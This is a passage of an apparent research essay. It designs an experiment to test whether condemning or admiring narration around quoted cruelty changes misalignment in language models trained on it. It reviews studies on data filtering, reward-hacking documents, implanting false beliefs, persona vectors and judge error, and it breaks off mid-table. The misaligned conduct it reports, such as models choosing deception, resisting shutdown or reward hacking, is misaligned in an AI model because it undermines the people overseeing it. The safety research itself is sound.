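The researchers also used a list of terms to filter out text about AI from the training data, along with negative mentions of other intelligent non-human beings. The filtered model chose misaligned actions 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered one. Much of the removed text presumably expressed disapproval of bad AI behaviour, since writing about AI includes research warning of deceptive systems and fiction with machines as villains. That disapproval evidently didn't make the text harmless. However, the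 filter removed about 9% of all pretraining documents, including neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the result doesn't show that warnings in particular caused the misaligned choices.

The rise from 45% to 51% after training on extra documents about misbehaving AIs may mean that the model had become more inclined to misbehave, or only that its choices had become less consistent. A model that guessed between the two actions would score 50%, and so would one that always chose the first one listed, because the researchers averaged the results over both orders of the actions.

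After identical post-training, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs was still the least misaligned. With a system message asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, it chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered model, with or without the system message, even though those documents had made it slightly worse before post-training.

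The effect of the examples depended on when the model read them. Bad examples inserted late in training could increase misalignment, and the increase could survive post-training. Good examples also worked when they came late. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% with good examples throughout pretraining and 15.2% with good examples in only about the last 1%. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, by contrast, late reflections barely changed the model's choices in dilemmas. The good examples may be easier to learn from late in training because they described AIs in situations very like the test questions, while the reflections were general and written about unrelated web pages.

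Stories were much less effective than these direct descriptions of AIs in high-stakes situations. Tice and colleagues tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and about 29,000 new stories about a virtuous being named only by a special token. The researchers suggest that stories are mostly plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply a gentle example to a serious dilemma. The same could be true of kitchen documents in pretraining, where a long narrative may contain only one sentence of judgement. But when the researchers told the model to act as the virtuous being from the stories, it did better than the unfiltered model, so it had learned something about that character even though the Assistant had not adopted it.

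### Personality tests with mixed results

The misalignment questions cover topics such as deception and shutdown. Tice and colleagues gave the pretrained models a personality test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions to look for broader changes in character. One question is whether it is acceptable to destroy somebody's business in revenge, and the answers range from talking the matter over to hacking the rival's systems. This is closer to Harrow's kind of malice than a question about an AI's shutdown.

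Some questions measure the *Dark Triad* traits of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy compared with the unfiltered model, but the lowest scores came from a model trained on filtered text plus documents about *misbehaving* AIs. The filtered model without extra documents scored higher on these traits than the unfiltered one. The researchers think this filtered model had learned too little about AI systems to predict how one would answer, which moved its choices closer to chance.

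The models differed little on the other questions, which measure the *Big Five* traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Pretraining documents can therefore change how a model answers questions about AI safety without a matching change in its general personality. If the kitchen documents changed the misalignment rate, that alone wouldn't show that the Assistant had become kinder or crueller to the people it talks to.

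### Toxic text as a source of contrast

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues that toxic text can help a model separate toxicity from other features, which might explain how harmful text could help in the long run. Tice and colleagues cite it to explain their surprising result after post-training. They suggest that if a model has seen plenty of bad behaviour early on, that behaviour may be easier to target in post-training.

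An invented example shows why separation matters. Suppose a model has seen little abuse and represents abuse and slang along similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Removing the abuse direction from its activations would also remove 0.8² = 64% of the squared length of the slang direction. The model would become politer but lose much of its ability to handle casual speech. If more examples of friendly slang and abusive formal prose reduced the similarity to 0.2, removing the abuse direction would remove only 4% of the slang direction's squared length. Post-training may have the same difficulty changing one feature without disturbing another, although it doesn't delete directions.

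The poor result for the safest web pages in *Safety Pretraining* fits this idea. So does another test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, where the smaller model read the harmful documents and was trained to write the reflections but not to predict the documents. It did hardly better than the plain model on the charter questions, so learning to predict the harmful text seems to have made the reflections more useful. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues' experiment suggests the opposite, since their model recognised toxicity better when it read toxic text without learning to predict it. The two studies measured different abilities, and neither settles whether a model needs to practise producing harmful text to learn what is wrong with it.

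If the idea is right, a stronger toxic persona direction straight after pretraining on Harrow's speeches could mean either that the model is more inclined to bully people or that it now represents bullying distinctly enough for post-training to suppress it. Both kitchen documents contain the speech, so the admiring version could provide some of this benefit too. The condemning version might provide more, because it puts Harrow's abuse beside a decent person's description of the same event, but none of these experiments compared the two versions.

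## Building the matched documents and training conditions

A direct test would train copies of one model on documents that differ only in the passage, the frame or both. The design below is a proposal based mostly on published methods. Its six core conditions combine two passages (a harmful one and a harmless one on the same topic) with three frames (endorsing, neutral and condemning). Each copy trains on documents from a single condition.

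The proposed experiment takes its layout from Liu and colleagues, who combined harmful and safe excerpts with two kinds of instruction and kept each safe excerpt within two words of its harmful partner's length. They put the excerpts in a prompt. The proposed experiment would instead train a model on them, and would vary the narrator's stance rather than the instruction.

### What the harmless passages are for

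Harrow's speech should appear in both an admiring frame and a condemning one, and so should a harmless speech, because the narrators' sentences are training text too and may affect the model themselves. Suppose, hypothetically, that models trained on Harrow's speech give misaligned answers 9% of the time with the admiring frame and 4% with the condemning one. If the rates for the harmless speech are 6% and 1%, the gap between frames is five points with either speech. Harrow's speech then adds three points in both frames, so the condemnation did not weaken its effect.

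For each frame f, the content effect is

C(f) = Y(harmful, f) − Y(harmless, f)

where Y is the outcome measured after training. In the example, C is three points for both frames. If disapproval weakens what the model learns from the passage, C(condemning) should be smaller than C(endorsing). The neutral frame shows whether condemnation lowers the content effect or endorsement raises it.

### Six short documents

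Here is one mild set, with the three frames as rows and the two speeches as columns:

| Frame | Harmful passage | Harmless passage |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing | Harrow met the new apprentice at the door, and what he said was right. "You're slow, and everyone here knows it. Cry if you like. Nobody is going to help you." A head cook ought to speak to a boy that way. | Harrow met the new apprentice at the door, and what he said was right. "You're early, and everyone here knows it. Sit if you like. Nobody is going to start yet." A head cook ought to speak to a boy that way. |
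| Neutral | Harrow met the new apprentice at the door, and what he said was brief. "You're slow, and everyone here knows it. Cry if you like. Nobody is going to help you." That was how the head cook spoke to the new boy. | Harrow met the new apprentice at the door, and what he said was brief. "You're early, and everyone here knows it. Sit if you like. Nobody is going to start yet." That was how the head cook spoke to the new boy. |
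| Condemning | Harrow met the new apprentice at the door, and what he said was wrong. "You're slow, and everyone here knows it. Cry if you like. Nobody is going to help you." No head cook ought to speak to a boy that way. | Harrow met the new apprentice at the door, and what he said was wrong. "You're early, and everyone here knows it. Sit if you like. Nobody is going to start yet." No head cook ought to speak to a boy that way. |

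Every frame has 25 words and refers to the speech twice. Each speech has 17 words, and the two speeches differ in four words. Unlike the original kitchen documents, these also describe Harrow the same way throughout, and only the narrator's judgement changes.

The harmless speech has to be bland, like "Sit if you like", so that the condemning narrator is only objecting to manners. If Harrow had instead promised that everyone would help the boy, the narrator would be condemning kindness. Training on that document might make a model worse, which would shrink C(condemning) and make disapproval look more protective than it is.

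Even with a bland speech for comparison, "that way" in the closing sentence refers back to the speech, so the same sentence praises cruelty in one column and a dull greeting in the other. A difference between content effects could therefore come from the narrator's opinion of cruelty as well as from Harrow's words. Separating the two requires controlling which words the model learns to predict, as some of the added arms do.

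### Matching the documents

Real training documents would be longer and more varied than these, with different narrators, settings and ways of expressing a judgement. *Believe It or Not* gives a reason to write them as recognisable documents, such as articles and reports. It found that synthetic documents of this kind implanted a false belief better than the same number of tokens of plain explanatory text making the same claim. Having a model revise each document once also helped, but a second revision made no difference or made the results slightly worse. In an experiment on narrators, a program should insert the harmful passage after the last revision, so that the revising model can't soften it.

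Identical words can split into different tokens if the characters next to them differ, so the speech should have the same spaces and quotation marks around it in every frame. A program can then confirm that the token sequences match. Liu and colleagues used hashes (short fingerprints computed from a text) for a similar check that the content was the same whether it came from the assistant or from a tool.

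Unequal lengths can produce a false result. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers shortened them to similar lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again. Condemnations could also run longer than endorsements, because a model asked to write disapproval tends to include an explanation.

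The documents should also match in register. The core frames should state their judgements plainly, even though mock praise is a natural way to condemn a bully, because several of the latents that affect misalignment in GPT-4o respond to sarcasm.

### Where the judgement comes

In the six documents, the narrator judges the speech both before and after it. In two further versions, the narrator would judge it only once, either before or after the speech, with the neutral sentence in the other position. If condemnation protects the model equally well when it comes only after the speech, it can't be working by making the speech easier to predict. Each version also needs a matching one in which the narrator endorses the speech.

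### Which words count in the loss

Other arms keep the documents the same and change which tokens the model learns to predict:

L = −Σᵢ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here mᵢ is 1 if token i counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't. The core conditions count every token. One added condition counts only the passage, and another counts only the frame. In every condition, the model still receives the whole document as input.

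The frame-only arm uses the loss masking that Wang, Finlayson and colleagues applied to toxic text. They also tried a harsher version that penalised the model for giving the most toxic tokens a high probability, but this made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. The harsher version would also be unsuitable here because it adds a penalty to the narrator's disapproval. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a method similar to the passage-only arm, placing a statement of a false fact before each training document and leaving that statement out of the loss.

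If the condemning frame helps when only the frame counts toward the training loss, the model may have learned the narrator's opinions without learning anything different from Harrow's words. If it helps when only the passage counts, the frame must have changed what the model learned from Harrow's words, because the model wasn't trained to write the narrator's.

The passage-only arm also provides a check on the setup. Its closing sentences don't count in the loss, so they can't affect training. Two sets of documents that differ only in those sentences should produce the same model, apart from tiny numerical differences, if the training order and other settings are the same. A larger difference would point to a mistake, such as a misplaced mask or one document leaking into the context of the next.

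Many training programs average the loss over the tokens that count toward it. In the example documents, the passage has 17 of the 42 words, so averaging would give each of its words about 2.5 times (42/17) as much weight in the passage-only arm as in the core. The program should instead sum the losses, or divide the sum by the same number in every arm.

### Who condemns, and what

A model might adopt a narrator's opinion mainly because the narrator sounds like the Assistant. To test this, the experimenter could replace the anonymous storyteller with a speaker who explains things like an assistant: "To be clear, I don't think a head cook should speak to a boy that way." An endorsing version would change "don't" to "do". If resemblance makes the narrator more influential, the assistant-like voice should increase both the benefit of condemnation and the harm of endorsement. If its polite manner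 matters instead, both versions should improve the model.

The benefit might also come from moral disapproval in general. To test this, one arm keeps Harrow's speech but has the narrator condemn something else. The narrator could open by saying that "the fish bill was wrong" and close with "No fish seller ought to charge a head cook that much." These sentences are as long as the originals and almost as stern. If they protect the model as well as condemning Harrow does, the narrator's attitude to the speech isn't the cause.

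A final arm deletes the speech and keeps the frame, so the narrator reports only that Harrow said something wrong. Descriptions can change behaviour without examples. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but didn't demonstrate it, and found that such documents could increase or decrease reward hacking. They present the work as preliminary. If the condemning frame has the same effect with or without the speech, the experiment has found an effect of narration and provides little evidence about quoted cruelty. Ordinary text should replace the deleted speech to keep the total amount of training the same.

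Most of these arms need both passages to estimate a content effect, and most need an endorsing and a condemning version. This adds eight conditions for the position of the judgement, eight for the loss, four for the assistant-like narrator, two for the misdirected condemnation and three for the deleted speech. With the six core conditions and a model trained only on ordinary text, the total is 32. Running the core conditions first would be sensible, because the added arms are meant to explain an effect that may not exist.

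### Choosing the harmful material

The comparison is only informative if the endorsing documents do measurable harm. If C(endorsing) is close to zero, there is no harm for condemnation to reduce, and similar results in every condition would not show whether the narrator matters. This is a real risk, because human-written documents have not reliably caused misalignment in fine-tuning experiments.

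More explicit harm doesn't reliably cause more misalignment, so making the speech crueller may not help. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, researchers fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on four kinds of harmful answer and rated the answers' explicitness separately from the trained models. They also measured how much pushing each trained model along the persona direction changed its loss on its own training data.

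| Training answers | Explicitness of harm | Effect of persona direction on loss | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

Misalignment peaked with the medical advice and then fell as the harm became more explicit. The table shows that brutality is a poor guide to which material will cause misalignment. It doesn't show that making a given speech more brutal would weaken its effect, because the researchers trained each model once and the four sets differ in subject as well as explicitness.

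Ranking the four sets by their effect on the loss gave the right order. Four sets can be ordered in 24 ways, so a measure unrelated to misalignment would produce the right one by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers call the result tentative. They also measured the effect after training, so the measure can't yet replace a trial run.

The form of the material also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote advice and opinions as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. In one pair, the Assistant either says that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos or writes a function that returns the same sentence. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. Li and colleagues think advice has more effect because it is more like the test questions. A story in which a cook insults a boy is also very unlike a user's request for help.

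Dangerous advice from a character would be closer. Harrow might tell the apprentice, "Put butter on that burn and get back to work," with "Put butter on that shelf and get back to work" as the harmless version. An existing set of 7,049 medical questions, each with a bad and a good answer, could supply more harmful advice. The good answers would not work well as the harmless versions, because a condemning narrator would be rejecting sound medical advice. Advice may have a stronger effect than insults, but it tests an abusive character less directly, so the experiment should include both and analyse them separately.

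A small trial could compare the two endorsing conditions for several kinds of material. The experimenter would keep the kinds with a clear content effect and then estimate that effect again with new documents and new training runs. The second estimate is necessary because chance usually inflates the largest effects in a trial.

A strong effect also lets the main comparison use far fewer answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misalignment from 20% to 10%, an experimenter needs about 200 answers from each of two models. A fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 from each, before allowing for differences between training runs.

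### Base model or chat model

The option that needs less compute is to fine-tune a finished chat model on the documents as plain text, with no user turn. The Assistant already exists, so any change in it must come from the documents. But fine-tuning on raw web pages can make a chat model answer like a web page, and its answers are then hard to score. Testing the model in a different format from the one used in training can also hide an effect. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, models fine-tuned in a plain-text format gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time in that format and 2.1% of the time in their own chat format.

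The training method could determine whether the endorsing documents have any effect. With insecure code, the same study found misalignment in 10.4% of answers from Qwen2.5-32B when it used LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible set of added weights, and in 1.3% at rank 64. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Bad medical advice, by contrast, produced rates above 20% with full fine-tuning at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. A trial on a small model could therefore lead researchers to reject material that would have worked on a larger one.

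The other route continues the pretraining of a base model on the documents and then gives every copy identical post-training. This is closer to the original question, because the model trains on the documents before it has an Assistant persona, which is also when it trains on most quoted cruelty. Tice and colleagues show how to do this late in training. They took a model that had finished pretraining and trained it on another billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half repeated from earlier data. They then trained it on 2.15 million instruction conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Each of their models trained from scratch took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which was too much for them to repeat runs.

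Adding the documents late in training makes repeats possible. If the hours needed are proportional to the number of tokens, 20,000 hours for 550 billion tokens is about 36 hours per billion. Training each model on one billion tokens of documents and about four billion of instruction data would then take roughly 180 hours, not counting the training on paired replies. Running the six core conditions six times each would take about 6,500 hours, compared with 720,000 if every model started from scratch.

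Giving every model the same post-training might remove a difference between them or even reverse it, as happened with Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AIs. The experimenter should save and test each model before and after post-training. The experimenter should also check results at more than one model size, since the benefit in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* did not carry over reliably from one size to another.

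The base-model route is the better main test. The chat-model route suits early trials and perhaps the added arms, but finding no effect there would not prove that the documents would have no effect in pretraining.

### Dose and ordinary text

Published doses vary widely. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* implanted a single fact through one pass of ordinary document training on 10,000 documents. At 500 tokens per document, that would be five million tokens, a hundredth of the synthetic text in Tice and colleagues' late training. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues replaced about 5% of their four billion tokens with documents from toxic Reddit threads, but a classifier rated only 34 million tokens, under 1% of the total, as definitely toxic. The proportion of harmful documents can therefore be much larger than the proportion of harmful tokens, and a report on the experiment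 should give both.

More documents don't always give a clearer result. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 on human-written pages at their lowest learning rate, doubling the number of examples from 500 to 1,000 raised the share of incoherent answers from 9% to 46%, while misalignment stayed at 0.4%. An experiment on narrators could use three doses, with documents with harmful passages making up 1%, 5% and 50% of the tokens. The smallest dose is closest to real pretraining data, and the largest is the most likely to reveal any effect of the endorsing documents.

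The remaining tokens should be ordinary text, with the same documents in the same order in every condition. Repeating data from the model's earlier training helps it keep its general abilities. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* mixed its special documents with an equal amount of this earlier data. Mixing may also weaken the effect, as it did with the influence of similar characters in *Story Imprinting*, which is another reason to include a high dose.

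Even at equal doses, the model may learn more from the endorsing documents if they are easier to learn. That could affect the results, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the training data fell. The experimenter should save several versions of the model during training and compare the conditions both at equal doses and at equal loss on the passage. The equal-dose comparison addresses the practical question, since developers choose the documents rather than the loss. The equal-loss comparison helps to show whether the frame did more than change the speed of learning.

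### Repeated runs

Random choices, such as the order of the documents, can change how the trained model behaves. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, one of four repeat runs gave too few misaligned answers for the researchers to compute a persona direction. With only one run per condition, a researcher could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the frame.

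The choice of passages also adds random variation to the results. Liu and colleagues used ten separate sets of harmful answers, and Wang, Finlayson and colleagues ran each method three times with a different selection and order of Reddit documents. The proposed experiment would also use a new set of passages for each repeat. Within a repeat, all six conditions would share the same passages, ordinary text and random settings, so that much of the variation cancels when the experimenter compares the conditions.

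Six repeats are a reasonable minimum. If frames made no difference, the chance that all six comparisons favour the same side would be 2/2⁶, or about 3%. With five repeats, the chance would be about 6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold however large the effect is. Six repeats would still be too few to measure a small effect precisely.

### Checking that readers see the intended stance

A frame that its writer considers condemning may seem neutral to another reader, or even admiring if the villain is entertaining. Before training, two people who don't know which condition each document belongs to should read a sample and mark whether the narrator approves of the speech, disapproves of it or does neither. They should also rate how unkind the narrator seems, to catch documents where the narrator condemns a harmless speech and so comes across as a bully.

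When Liu and colleagues had people label model replies blind, their agreement reached 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stance may be harder to judge, but much lower agreement would mean the frames are unclear. If one document in a set fails, the experimenter should discard all six, because removing only the failures would leave different passages in different conditions.

A simple program can check for accidental clues by trying to predict each document's stance from its length, punctuation and number of sentences. If it is right more than one time in three, the frames still differ in ways unrelated to attitude.

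The experimenter should also run the test on the model before training, since GPT-4 sometimes misclassified mention as use in Gligorić and colleagues' study. If the model can't detect the narrator's disapproval of Harrow, equal results for the endorsing and condemning documents would only show that it missed the difference between them. A base model can't reliably answer a question about stance, but the experimenter can add "The writer thinks Harrow was" to the end of each document and compare the probabilities of "right" and "wrong". Since the example frames already contain those words, this check needs frames that express the judgement in other ways.

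## Measuring the outcome and reading the result

The main question is how the narrator affects the model's disposition, but the experimenter also needs to measure reproduction and knowledge. If the model never learned Harrow's speeches, a low misalignment rate is little evidence that the narrator had an effect.

### The outcomes

| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Misalignment rate | Share of answers to unrelated questions that a judge scores as coherent and misaligned |
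| Reproduction | Probability of the exact speech after a neutral opening that is the same for every model |
| Knowledge | Questions about what Harrow said, and about which of several new remarks are bullying |
| Persona shift | Movement along the persona direction at the start of the reply to an ordinary request |
| Conduct near the training text | Misalignment rate on questions reworded to resemble the documents |

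Training on the harmful passage should increase reproduction and knowledge, whatever the frame. If the models trained on condemning documents assign the speech a much lower probability than the other models do, they may behave better only because they learned less.

The misalignment questions shouldn't mention kitchens, apprentices or bullying. Liu and colleagues decided which questions were too close to their harmful material by reading only the questions, before they looked at any results. They also grouped the 35 that remained into 16 families, so that several versions of one question didn't count as separate evidence. The experimenter should report results for each question as well as the average, which can hide differences between questions. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, the average misalignment rate under a coding prompt rose with the share of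 insecure code, but on some questions the rate peaked partway and then fell. Repeated training runs confirmed that this pattern wasn't noise.

Harrow would most plausibly teach rudeness, which the usual scoring doesn't count as misalignment. A second score should therefore measure how contemptuous the model is towards users who admit a mistake or ask for help.

Experimenters also need a rule for incoherent answers. In an experiment in *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a model gave 1,200 answers. Of these, 918 were coherent, and 54 of the coherent answers were misaligned. The misalignment rate is 5.9% of coherent answers but 4.5% of all answers. Liu and colleagues divide by all answers, so that the denominator doesn't change when one condition makes a model ramble more than another. The cut-off for coherence also varies. Liu and colleagues require a score of at least 50, while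 *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) discards only answers below 30. An experimenter can defend either choice if they fix it before training, and should report the share of incoherent answers beside the misalignment rate.

To test for conditional misalignment, each ordinary question needs two matched versions that resemble the documents. One should use their setting, so "I keep getting orders wrong at work" could become "I'm the new apprentice in a kitchen and I keep getting orders wrong." The other should borrow the narrator's tone, as in "My head cook spoke to me in a way no head cook ought to."

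### Fixing and checking the persona direction

The experimenter should choose the persona vector, the layer and the test requests before training any of the models. Otherwise it would be easy to pick the layer with the most striking difference afterwards. A base model has no Assistant yet, so on that route the vector should come from the copy trained only on ordinary text, after its post-training and before anyone examines the other copies. That copy is also the starting point for measuring the shift. The experimenter can divide the shift by the distance between the average for responses given under instructions to be evil and the average for responses given under instructions to be harmless. A shift of 1 would then equal that whole distance.

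Testing on ordinary requests matters because readouts respond to quoted material. Gupta and colleagues tested two deception probes that other researchers had trained for Llama-3.3-70B. The probes' false-alarm rates ranged from 87% to 100% when the model recited an actor's lines, such as a false excuse, spoke sarcastically or played a "wrong answers only" game. The rates were below 36% when it translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie. A persona direction could make similar mistakes with quoted cruelty, but an ordinary request, such as one for a bread recipe, contains no quotation to cause them.

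After training, the experimenter should steer each model with the fixed direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* sets two conditions for a claim about a direction: the direction's value must predict a behaviour, and changing that value must change the behaviour. The direction that Liu and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20B met only the first condition, because steering with random directions changed the misalignment rate about as much as steering with that direction did. The steering test on Harrow's models needs the same comparison with random directions.

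A steering test can fail for several reasons. Later training can weaken a direction's effect on the model. In the Apertus-8B replication by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, evil vectors extracted during most of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished chat model, though vectors for impoliteness mostly still worked. The effect also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that many lost much of their effect when the model had to summarise a text or write an email. The steering test should therefore use the same kinds of question as the main outcome.

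Gupta and colleagues add that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for controlling it. A direction that fails at steering may still be usable for measuring the behaviour, but it can't support a claim about causes. If steering works in the models trained on endorsing documents but fails in those trained on condemning ones, comparing their shifts is unsafe, and the experimenter should extract the vector again from each model. The new extraction may also fail. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a direction that researchers couldn't extract from a model with the standard method but could transfer from a related fine-tuned version. The paper leaves open whether its overall map of persona vectors still holds after fine-tuning.

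### Content effect and protection

The content effect C compares the harmful passage with the harmless one in the same frame, and *protection* is the share of it that condemnation removes:

protection = 1 − C(condemning) / C(endorsing)

It is 0% if condemnation makes no difference, 100% if the harmful passage has no effect inside a condemning frame, and negative if condemnation makes matters worse. Here is an invented set of persona shifts:

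| Frame | Harmful passage | Harmless passage | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Condemning | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.50 |

Protection is 1 − 0.50/0.70 ≈ 29%. Using only the harmful passages, where the fall is from 0.80 to 0.45, would overstate protection as 44%. The frame alone accounts for 0.15 of that 0.35 fall, because the same 0.15 fall appears with the harmless passages (from 0.10 to −0.05). The other 0.20 is the difference between the content effects (0.70 − 0.50).

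If C(neutral) were also 0.50, the difference would come from the admirer's praise and not from the condemnation.

Protection is unstable when C(endorsing) is close to zero. Suppose the true content effects are 0.10 for endorsing and 0.05 for condemning, so that protection is 50%. If chance lowers the measured C(endorsing) to 0.05, protection appears to be zero, and at 0.01 it appears to be −400%. The main result should therefore be the difference C(endorsing) − C(condemning), with its interval, and the protection ratio should appear only if C(endorsing) is well above zero.

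For misalignment rates, the answer can also depend on the scale. In the earlier example, Harrow's speech raises the rate from 6% to 9% in the endorsing frame and from 1% to 4% in the condemning one. The increase is three percentage points in both frames, so condemnation gives no protection on that scale. But the speech multiplies the odds of a misaligned answer by about 1.5 in the endorsing frame and 4.1 in the condemning one, which makes condemnation look harmful. Percentage points are the better choice if the concern is how many extra users get a bad answer. The experimenter has to choose the scale before seeing the results.

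### How many training runs

To have an 80% chance of telling a misalignment rate of 10% from one of 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

independent answers. Answers from one trained model aren't independent, since a run that happens to turn out nasty will be nasty on many questions. If the correlation between answers from the same run is ρ and each run supplies m answers, the required number grows by a factor of

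1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 answers per run and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the experimenter needs about 853 answers per condition, or 18 runs. A correlation of 0.10 would require 51 runs. A trial has to estimate the correlation, because even a small one increases the number of runs needed.

Sampling more answers takes less compute than training more models, but it can reduce the number of runs needed only slightly below 10. With 500 answers per run, 10 runs per condition would be enough, and even with unlimited answers the experimenter would still need 431 × 0.02 ≈ 9 runs. The minimum of six proposed earlier would therefore be enough only to detect a larger difference.

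These figures are for comparing two conditions. The difference between two content effects involves four conditions, and its variance is about twice as large if the four are equally noisy. Detecting a five-point difference between content effects would take about 35 runs per condition with 50 answers per run, or 19 runs with 500 answers. At the earlier estimate of 180 hours per model, 19 runs in each of four conditions would take about 13,700 hours on an H100. Using the same passages and random settings across conditions should reduce this total, but only a trial can show by how much.

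The calculation also treats the questions as fixed. To generalise to other questions and other cruel speeches, the analysis has to allow for variation in both. Liu and colleagues did this by recomputing their result thousands of times, each time randomly drawing questions and sets of harmful answers with replacement. The narrator experiment could do the same with questions and training runs.

### When condemnation seems to do nothing

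A comparison that finds no significant difference doesn't show that condemnation has no effect. For example, the data on Enkhbayar's warnings on insecure code were compatible with both a large reduction and none. To claim that condemnation offers no protection, researchers need an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any effect big enough to matter.

The experimenter first sets a margin, the smallest difference between content effects that would matter. In the invented example, a margin of 0.10 corresponds to protection of about 14%. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against a difference of +0.10 or more and the other against a difference of −0.10 or less. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.10 and +0.10. An interval from −0.04 to 0.08 would support the claim that condemnation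 makes no important difference. An interval from −0.15 to 0.21 also includes zero, but it would leave the question open because it extends beyond the margin.

If two misalignment rates near 7.5% are truly equal, a study needs about 3,000 independent answers per condition for an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than two percentage points. If answers within a run have a correlation of 0.02, each condition needs at least 60 runs, however many answers each run supplies. The persona shift may be a more practical basis for claiming that the narrator gives no protection, because it gives every run a continuous score and doesn't depend on rare bad answers.

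### Errors by the judge

A language model usually decides which answers are misaligned, and it makes mistakes. Its *sensitivity* q₁ is the share of truly misaligned answers that it flags, and its *specificity* q₀ is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these errors distort a rate. In terms of misalignment, if the true rate is θ, the judge will on average report

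p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Liu and colleagues compared their judge with human labels and found a sensitivity of 85.1% and a specificity of 98.9%. With these values, a true rate of 10% would appear as 9.5%, 5% as 5.3%, and zero as 1.1%. Solving the equation for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The 95% interval for that specificity runs from 97.6% to 100%, so all the answers behind a reported rate of 2% might be false positives. Uncertainty about specificity matters most when misalignment is rare. At a true rate of 10%, with equal numbers of human labels on misaligned and acceptable answers, uncertainty about specificity adds about seven times as much variance to the corrected rate as uncertainty about sensitivity. People should therefore spend most of their labelling time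 on acceptable answers, which are also easier to find.

If the judge makes the same errors in every condition, the protection ratio needs no correction. The term 1 − q₀ drops out of each content effect, and the factor q₀ + q₁ − 1 cancels when one content effect is divided by the other. But the errors may well differ. A model trained on condemning documents might wrap cruel advice in moral language, and the judge might miss it more often. Suppose this model and a comparison model both give misaligned answers 10% of the time, but the judge catches 85% of the comparison model's bad answers and only 55% of this model's. With false positives adding about one percentage point to each, the measured rates would be about 9.5% and 6.5%, and an experimenter could mistake the gap for protection.

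Correcting both rates with the same error estimates wouldn't remove that gap. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured judge quality as q₀ + q₁ − 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison, correcting with shared error estimates gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In simulations with a weak judge, this kind of correction could give worse results than no correction.

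A follow-up audit by Liu and colleagues gives a reason to expect that a judge's errors in misalignment research will be uneven across conditions. A human reader checked 80 answers, chosen partly because they were hard to judge, and confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged but found another 20 that it had missed. Every missed answer came from a condition that pushed the model to continue harmful behaviour or follow an attack. For the narrator experiment, people should label a sample of answers from each condition without knowing which model wrote them, and the experimenter should estimate the judge's errors separately for each condition.

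The scoring rule can matter as much as the errors. Gupta and colleagues rescored the answers of a model fine-tuned on bad legal advice. The misalignment rate was 26.9% if a score of exactly 30 counted as acceptable and 42.0% if it counted as misaligned. Averaging over the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gave 32.7% either way. For another model, the rate for the same set of answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and the boundary. Gupta and colleagues also object that a common judging prompt includes the leading remark that the researcher is worried the model might be harmful, though their own experiment used a prompt with the same remark. Using the same judge and scoring rule for all conditions would prevent some of these differences from being mistaken for an effect of the narrator.

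### What the possible results would mean

The table lists the main patterns. "Clear" means the interval excludes zero, and "equal" or "near zero" means an equivalence test supports that description.

| Result | Account it favours | Main doubt |
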